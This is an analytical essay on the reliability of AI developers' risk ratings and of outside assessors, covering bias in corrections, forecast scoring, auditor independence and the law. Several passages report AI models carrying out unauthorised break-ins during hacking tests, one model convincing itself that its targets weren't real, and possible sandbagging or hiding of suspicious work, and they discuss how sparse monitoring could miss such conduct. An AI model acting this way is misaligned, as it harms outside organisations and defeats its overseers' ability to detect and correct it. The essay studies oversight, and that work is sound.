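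A developer may have good reasons to use different settings for its danger tests and its advertised scores. It may keep an old set-up for the danger tests so that it can compare new models with earlier ones, or the strongest settings may cost too much to use on every test. It can address suspicion by running a few danger tests with the settings behind its advertised scores and publishing both sets of results.

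The check is less useful in cybersecurity, where a developer can use the same score to advertise a model and to assess its danger. OpenAI advertised Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and also had reason to treat that ability as dangerous. The check doesn't work for good behaviour either, because a developer wants a reassuring score for both its customers and its risk rating. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" at launch, while the UK institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both could be true in different situations, but readers needed the outside test to learn about the attacks.

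### When both parties use the same weak test

Two parties who use the same weak test will agree with each other. Suppose a model's true success rate is *t*, the test's poor tools lower its score by *w*, and chance adds *e₁* to the developer's score and *e₂* to the outsider's. The gap between them is:

(*t* − *w* + *e₂*) − (*t* − *w* + *e₁*) = *e₂* − *e₁*

The weakness *w* no longer appears when the two results are compared, because both tests share it. If the model could solve 70 percent of the tasks with good tools, but the test's tools let it solve only 40 percent, both parties will report about 40 percent. Repeating more tests of this kind will make their agreement look more convincing but won't bring either result closer to 70 percent.

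Sandbagging could mislead the developer and the outside tester in the same way, and METR describes a similar difficulty with tests of behaviour. Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, and METR was reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out, since testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

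For its study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR therefore relied less on artificial tests of misbehaviour and also used records of real incidents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without permission, but couldn't have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. Developers and outsiders who had only repeated the same simulated scenarios could easily have missed the evidence in those records.

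Outsiders can also check a developer's tests for gaps. The research organisation Transluce will do this for the behaviour tests that OpenAI runs after training, under an agreement with OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Somebody still has to build a test to cover any gap Transluce finds, preferably with new tasks and different tools, so that the outsider has a real chance of reaching a different result from the developer.

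## Comparing past risk ratings with what happened later

Outsiders who build a new test for a model still have to guess how it will behave once people use it. Months later, more is known: incidents have come to light, slower studies have finished, and the developer may have found mistakes in its own records. If the developer's risk ratings were unbiased, this new information should lead it to raise them about as often as it lowers them. The original ratings were probably too optimistic if nearly all the corrections are increases.

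A later risk rating can correct an earlier one only if both describe the same system on the same date. If the rating rises because the model is newer, both ratings may have been right. The useful evidence is what a developer says in August about how dangerous its February models were in February.

If corrections are independent and an unbiased developer is equally likely to correct a rating up or down, the probability that all *n* corrections go up is (1/2)ⁿ. The table compares this with the probability for a biased developer, whose corrections each have a three-quarters chance of going up.

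| Corrections, all upwards | Probability without bias | Probability for the biased developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Five upward corrections in a row would be hard to explain by chance, but one or two would be weak evidence of bias. A mix of upward and downward corrections wouldn't show that a developer is unbiased, since even the biased developer has a 76 percent chance of making at least one downward correction in five.

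The assumption of equal chances is also questionable, because underestimates are easier to discover than overestimates. An incident can reveal that a rating was too low, but few events reveal that one was too high. Suppose a developer errs equally often in both directions, and later discovers 40 percent of its underestimates and 10 percent of its overestimates. Then 80 percent of its corrections will be upward, and it has a 33 percent chance of making five upward corrections in a row even though its ratings are unbiased.

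The labels also limit downward corrections, because three of Anthropic's four February ratings were already some form of "very low" and could hardly go lower. Developers could test their ratings more fairly by reviewing every one after a fixed period, such as a year, instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

### The ratings that Anthropic raised

Anthropic has made one correction that fits the test. In February 2026 it rated the risk from "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" as "very low but not negligible". According to thezvi, it reclassified that February risk as "low" in section 4.6.1 of the August report. ai.rud.is confirms that the change concerned non-novel weapons, meaning those that already exist. The rating for novel weapons was "low" in both reports.

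The reason was the eleven-month gap in the biological filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The Next Web notes that the gap was still open when Anthropic published the February rating. Both ratings cover the same models, date and type of harm, and only Anthropic's knowledge changed. The correction was needed even though Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, because a rating describes the chance of harm, and that chance was higher than Anthropic had thought.

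The misalignment rating is much harder to interpret. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's models of summer 2025. Anthropic's February rating, which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, was almost the same. The August rating of "low" mainly covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, which were more capable, so the risk itself may have grown.

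Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. In February it counted harm that a model caused "inadvertently", including innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in August it excluded honest mistakes. The narrower definition should have lowered the rating if nothing else had changed.

Anthropic also did not say that its February misalignment rating had been wrong. It raised the rating in August as a precaution after the cybersecurity incidents, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi thinks that position is harder to defend because Anthropic had just found its February weapons rating too low.

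The rating for automated research also rose, from "very low" in February's summary table to "low" in August, but again for newer models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is more relevant because it assesses those same newer models. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's statement about the threshold was too reassuring, even though its risk rating was right. This is only a possible second case, because METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

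That leaves one clear upward correction, and a single correction would be upward half the time even without any bias. If we also counted the misalignment rating, the chance of both being upward would be one in four.

Anthropic has corrected the facts behind its ratings more often than the ratings themselves. For example, it tries to keep models' written reasoning out of the reward calculation in training, but it keeps finding leaks. In August, it estimated that leaks had affected 0.2 percent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that it had believed it had removed almost all such leaks before finding more.

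These corrections all make the situation look worse, but a search for leaks can only increase the number of known leaks. It is more telling that Anthropic repeatedly thought it had almost finished the search. At least one other correction went in the opposite direction, when Anthropic told METR that a faulty experiment had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at hiding suspicious work than it was.

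### Incidents and what developers had said before them

None of the known incidents in 2026 was a catastrophe, so they mainly test the assumptions behind the ratings and whether the ratings left out something important.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

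Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one incident per 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 such tests would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that there were not many more such break-ins, provided that Claude could recognise them in the transcripts.

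The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February risk report. It went undetected for about seven months, compared with about three for the April incident, which was the earliest known when Casar complained to Anthropic about the delay. Anthropic could use the January incident for a second clean test by working out what it would have said about sabotage in February had it known about it. The four cases shouldn't count as four separate corrections, though, because they share a partner and a type of misconfiguration.

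It's debatable whether these incidents were misalignment. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, says the company told Congress that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. He says in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it later backed away from this claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't fully explain one case that Casar describes, in which Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then wrongly convinced itself that they weren't.

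The incidents are also relevant to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model. According to thezvi, part of that argument is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that Anthropic would notice at least once. But ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all involved a kind of traffic that Anthropic monitored only 0.2 percent of. If an incident had 100 steps and the software sampled each one independently at that rate, it would have an 18 percent chance of sampling at least one. Anthropic monitors its most common coding agents much more closely, so its argument may still hold for them.

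The UK AI Security Institute's July tests were a further cause for concern, recording 19 distinct actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show which model was more likely to misbehave, because that comparison also requires knowing how often the institute ran each one.

| Incident | What the developer had said | Did the incident contradict it? |
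|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback platforms ran without biological filters until April 2026 | Risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" | Yes, and Anthropic raised the rating |
| Claude entered real systems during hacking tests, from January 2026 | Sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" | It contradicted the belief that the tests were isolated, but not necessarily the rating |
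| Mythos 5 acted against real targets in the UK institute's tests in July | Misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" | Partly, though the institute had removed the usual safeguards |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | No model yet designated Critical in cybersecurity | Mostly outside the rating |
| Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, as Anthropic disclosed in October | Misalignment risk "low" | No, because the rating concerned catastrophes |

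OpenAI's rating mostly didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in because the rating described what models could do, not whether OpenAI could contain them. A model can break into one company without meeting the Critical definition, which requires attacks across many well-protected systems. OpenAI first used the Critical designation in September, for GPT-6 Astra, so that didn't correct its earlier rating either. OpenAI could correct it by rating the agents involved in the break-in against the same definition.

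Google and Meta have no row in the table. METR's study of internal models at both companies examined what their agents could plausibly have done, so it doesn't provide an incident to compare with an earlier rating. The missing rows shouldn't count as evidence that Google's and Meta's ratings were accurate.

The ratings can also be compared with deliberate misuse by customers. Anthropic (2026) describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include biological misuse and conventional weapons. These cases don't contradict the rating for known weapons, because Anthropic's threat model already assumes that some people will try to misuse its models. To judge the rating, we would also need to know how many people tried, but Anthropic's count leaves out those it didn't catch.

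### Ratings that may have been too cautious

Developers also make precautionary classifications, which could turn out to be overestimates. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it couldn't rule out the danger, and in August 2026 it chose a higher misalignment rating than it thought its arguments required. These decisions show that Anthropic doesn't always resolve doubts in its own favour. But because Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out the danger in 2025, we couldn't call that decision a mistake unless someone showed that the danger was absent.

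The best evidence of this kind comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing a novice's chance of success or nearly tripling it.

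Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 had found that AI multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 when they wrote plans for acquiring a weapon. The laboratory result suggests that help with a plan may not lead to success in the laboratory, in which case written tests would overstate the danger. But the laboratory trial's interval includes 2.53 and, barely, the 2.8 that Anthropic used as its threshold for stronger safeguards. The two trials measured different things, so this doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed those safeguards. A laboratory trial needs many participants when few of them succeed. With 153, this one could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

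The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can help us judge ratings from that period but reveals little about Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2, which are far more capable. Novices may have missed abilities that a more experienced user would have drawn out. A study of novices also can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who matters more to the rating for novel weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic cites an uplift of 1.42 times from a study of 2025 models. He finds increases of that size less worrying than the possibility that AI will let people do things they couldn't do at all.

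On balance, the trial is some evidence that developers weren't underestimating how much their 2025 models could help novices. It supports a downward correction less strongly than the evidence behind Anthropic's upward one, because the trial left the question of uplift open, while the February weapons rating did not account for a known, specific gap.

### What a record without catastrophes can show

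Developers can also point out that no release so far has led to a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that a release leads to one. If the releases are independent and all have the same risk, the chance that *n* of them pass without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

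For 20 releases, this comes to 13.9 percent each.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest compatible risk per release |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

This doesn't mean that a release has a 14 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. There may be excellent reasons to think the risk is far smaller, but they have to come from tests and safeguards, not from the clean record. Real releases also share training methods and safeguards, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 independent ones would. And the newest model may be more dangerous than any in the record.

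Counting conversations instead of releases lowers the risk limit for each unit counted, but not for the whole period. For large *n*, the highest compatible risk is about 3/*n*. The people on Anthropic's feedback platforms generated 133 million exchanges. If none involved dangerous misuse, the limit is about one case in 44 million exchanges, which would still allow an average of three cases in another 133 million.

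A clean record is more informative about common failures than about rare ones. If a model tried to sabotage one conversation in a million, and people noticed and reported half of those attempts, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66 reports. Receiving no reports would be strong evidence that the true rate was much lower.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

A developer could provide much better evidence by publishing numerical forecasts of events that happen often enough to tally. It could, for example, give the probability that outside testers will get past a new model's safeguards within thirty days, or that a search of old records will find another unauthorised break-in. It could also forecast whether its next model will score above 85 percent on CoBench, the level Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff. The August report's misalignment rating covers only existing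 models, and thezvi would like future reports to assess upcoming models too.

Two common scores for such forecasts are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better on both. Suppose two forecasters each predict ten events, and two of the events happen.

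| | Forecaster who always says 2% | Forecaster who always says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast minus actual frequency | −18 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The second forecaster does better on both scores, but only the first row shows the direction of the error. If the events were bad, a negative average over many forecasts would be direct evidence of an optimistic bias.

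The logarithmic score is more useful than the Brier score for small probabilities. If one developer gives an event a probability of 1 percent, another gives it 0.1 percent, and the event happens, their Brier penalties are nearly identical, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties, 4.6 and 6.9, reflect the tenfold difference much better.

Forecasts could reveal a bias fairly quickly. If a developer gives 40 independent bad events a 10 percent chance each, it should expect about four to happen. If ten happen, the forecasts were very probably too low, because ten or more would happen only about 0.5 percent of the time if the forecasts were accurate. Waiting for the developer to correct 40 risk ratings would take many years.

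A developer could make itself look good by choosing easy forecasting questions, so outsiders should choose at least some of them. The developer might also fix a problem it had forecast, which would make an accurate warning look like a false alarm. To allow for this, it could give one forecast for the current model and another for the model after the planned fix, and let outsiders keep testing the unfixed version in isolation.

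If a developer regularly expected two break-ins and got ten, readers would have good reason to distrust its "very low" risk ratings too. Good forecasts of small failures, however, wouldn't prove that a developer can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which may have quite different causes. Developers should also publish a numerical range for each label. Readers could then tell whether a correction like Anthropic's, from "very low but not negligible" to "low", was a minor adjustment or meant the risk had been ten times higher than stated.

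## Who pays, appoints and gives access to outside assessors

When a developer chooses and pays its own outside assessor, the assessor also has a reason to be optimistic, because it may not be hired again after a harsh report. Researchers have measured this effect unusually well in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that changed this arrangement.

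Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit, based on an auditor's visits in each of three seasons. In the trial's control group, plants that reported a payment had paid their auditor about 24,000 rupees on average. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

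The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

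Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the repeats | 19% | 14% |
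| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit. In the repeat measurements, 59 percent exceeded it.

Audit firms that worked under both arrangements were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the new rules didn't simply attract more honest firms. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with the new arrangement. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, and the estimated fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers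 cap the most extreme readings.

A simple formula shows why the changes reinforce each other. Let *G* be the future business an auditor gains by being lenient, *q* the chance that somebody repeats the reading, and *L* what the auditor loses if the repeat exposes it. An auditor who thinks only of money will understate pollution when:

*G* > *q* × *L*

If *G* is 10,000 rupees and *q* is 20 percent, the loss *L* has to exceed 50,000 rupees to deter the auditor. Random assignment reduces *G*, repeat readings raise *q*, and better pay raises *L* because the auditor has more to lose. The researchers introduced these changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. False reports were common under the old system, even though it threatened dishonest auditors with losing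 their certificates and stopped a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

We can't apply the Gujarat numbers to AI. A technician can measure a factory's waste water again within days, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, so an AI assessor can more easily bias a judgement without anyone noticing. Credit ratings are closer to AI risk ratings in this respect. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

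### The terms that AI developers offer

AI developers choose their assessors, as Gujarat's plants did, but the other terms vary widely. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic had already announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. A separate CNA report describes the terms of a pilot assessment that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

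| Arrangement | Payer | Access | Scope | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | METR, which takes no money from AI companies | The unredacted report and other internal material | One risk report | Anthropic could veto publication |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR | Close to an employee's, without customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
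| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Attempts to make models misbehave, tests of alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | CNA names no payer | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents | A broad public summary, with redactions that the assessors couldn't disclose independently |

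Anthropic wants assessors that don't depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture directly, as Clubic points out. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture has many other clients, so the firm as a whole should be less afraid of losing Anthropic, though the team that does the work may still be. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, which would be much closer to the central fund in Gujarat.

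METR has taken no money from companies. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR accepts free access to companies' models and needs their cooperation for much of its work. A developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access. Continued access would be part of *G* in the formula for Gujarat's auditors.

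David Sacks and other critics also doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could lead an assessor to go easy on the company, or to overstate the danger if the assessor shares its staff's worries about AI. METR has publicly called one of Anthropic's published arguments inadequate, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence: AI companies shouldn't own or govern their assessors or have other significant business with them, and no assessor should accept a reward that depends on its findings. The last condition is the hardest to enforce, because a reward for leniency doesn't have to be written into a contract. Auditors in Gujarat knew that plants were more likely to rehire a lenient firm.

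A developer can also get an optimistic answer from honest assessors by choosing the most lenient one. Suppose there are five, and their errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. If the developer can tell from their past work which is the most lenient and picks that one, it should expect an estimate of about a quarter of the true risk. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to regulators' practice of sending examiners into large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

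### What assessors can see and what they can publish

Access inside a company is much better than access to a finished report, but it still has limits. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

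Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because METR's staff may also work with competitors. Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when a question really justifies it. This compromise is reasonable for most questions, but it works less well when a risk depends on a design choice the assessors don't know about, since they wouldn't know to ask.

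A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. Suppose a company has ten areas where safeguards could fail, and three serious gaps that are each equally likely to be in any area. An assessor who has time to examine only three areas thoroughly will miss all three gaps about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), and could then truthfully report finding no serious problems. In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. They reported vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

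Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that the team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute. Six people can investigate a few important claims well, but their silence about everything else doesn't imply approval.

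If companies can veto publication, the published reviews can be more favourable than the full set, even if nobody edits them. Suppose reviewers write seven favourable reviews and three unfavourable ones, and companies block two of the unfavourable ones. Favourable reviews then make up 88 percent of those published, instead of 70 percent. METR's critical review of Anthropic's automated research rating did appear, so Anthropic doesn't block everything it dislikes. But readers can't tell from published reviews how many others companies blocked, or whether reviewers softened their wording to avoid a veto.

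Anthropic now offers outside assessors three levels of access. At the first, an assessor conducts a narrow investigation and needs permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. At the second, an assessor receives more information and can publish without permission. Only METR has the third, which adds access close to an employee's. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

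These terms are better than a veto, but Anthropic didn't offer them at first. CNA reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and let assessors disclose any limits on their access.

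OpenAI's summer pilot gave the public much less. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. Both organisations expect more transparency in future assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He hopes they are a first step towards it.

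### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors inside a company also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.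 Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI rejects this account. It says all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside assessor. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's research leaders as saying the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The research leaders also wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

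The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI's statements don't describe the additional breach, but the company usually keeps employment matters private, so its silence fits either account. Both accounts could also be partly true if the researchers broke rules that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against other people. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that METR declined to comment.

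The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hadn't happened by late November, since METR was one of the four organisations that OpenAI signed agreements with that month. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, which is harder to check. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects this to happen whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

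Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow them to share will probably say too little, which could bias an assessment even if every assessor is independent. The missing information is likely to be about problems, because criticising a safeguard takes more courage than praising one. Anthropic has told its staff that, apart from the excluded categories, they can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. If the company honours it, a written rule like this protects employees as well as confidential information.

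### Two proposals for stronger assessments

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would verify what a company claims about safety and judge its practices against outside standards. They grade audits by how much an auditor must take on trust. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for all developers of highly capable models. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

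Their proposal addresses several of the problems in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also recommends a separate body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held, which would be useful for a model that changes every few weeks.

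Charnock and colleagues focus on assessors who work inside the developer. They recommend continuously assessing at least three things: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, which permissions and security controls restrict those agents, and whether the models have aims their developer didn't intend. The assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months, including any recommendations the company hadn't dealt with. They would also tell readers if a redaction materially affected a conclusion.

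The proposal also covers how a company should respond to an assessor's findings. A senior employee would be formally responsible for the response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish its plan for adopting recommendations and report on its progress. Charnock and colleagues eventually want assessors to take especially serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails. Without such a route, even an assessor with perfect access can do little more than publish its findings if the company ignores them.

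Developers object to outside assessors mainly because they worry about secrecy, and the worry has some basis. An assessor could carry commercial secrets to a rival, and an outside organisation gives hackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping assessors' computers on the developer's premises, as OpenAI did in its pilot. METR's team at Anthropic also does not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

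However, some protections make the assessment worse. An escort may discourage staff from speaking frankly, and a long waiting period between jobs excludes some of the few people who understand how these models work. Private interviews would help staff speak frankly without giving assessors any more documents.

The burden on developers is probably a weaker objection. Assessments take time from engineers who could be doing other safety work, and larger teams of assessors would take more. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce this burden. Assessors who work continuously can also do much of their work before a model is ready, so they are less likely to delay its launch.

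The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to overcome. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, so the researchers could assign them at random and drop a bad one. Only a few organisations can currently assess the most capable AI models in depth. If a regulator had only two qualified assessors, random assignment would achieve little, and disqualifying one would leave a monopoly. The shortage also affects who writes the rules. Contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI or could sell audits. They know the subject well, but they would benefit from a large market for audits.

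Assessors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see its problems as the staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial. Changing assessors regularly might help, but it didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat, where plants could still choose their next auditor. However, assessors who have spent months inside a company also know where to look for problems.

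A better remedy is for a second team to repeat some of the first team's work. If an assessor had misreported 29 percent of its results, as Gujarat's auditors did with their readings, repeating ten results chosen at random would reveal at least one false result about 97 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were false, the chance would fall to 18 percent. The second team could repeat a test or check again whether a filter covers every user. It couldn't repeat a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" in the same way, so it would have to make its own judgement before seeing the first team's.

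### What the law requires

Illinois comes closest to requiring the audits that these papers propose. Its SB 315 (2026) requires large developers of highly capable models to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Since the developer retains the auditor, it will presumably choose and pay the auditor too. Gujarat's plants hired their auditors the same way before the trial, so the auditor's independence will depend heavily on how the state enforces the law.

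California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a similar framework and to disclose to what extent outside assessors were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach closely.

A 2025 version of California bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out certain audits and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

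Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. There are exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

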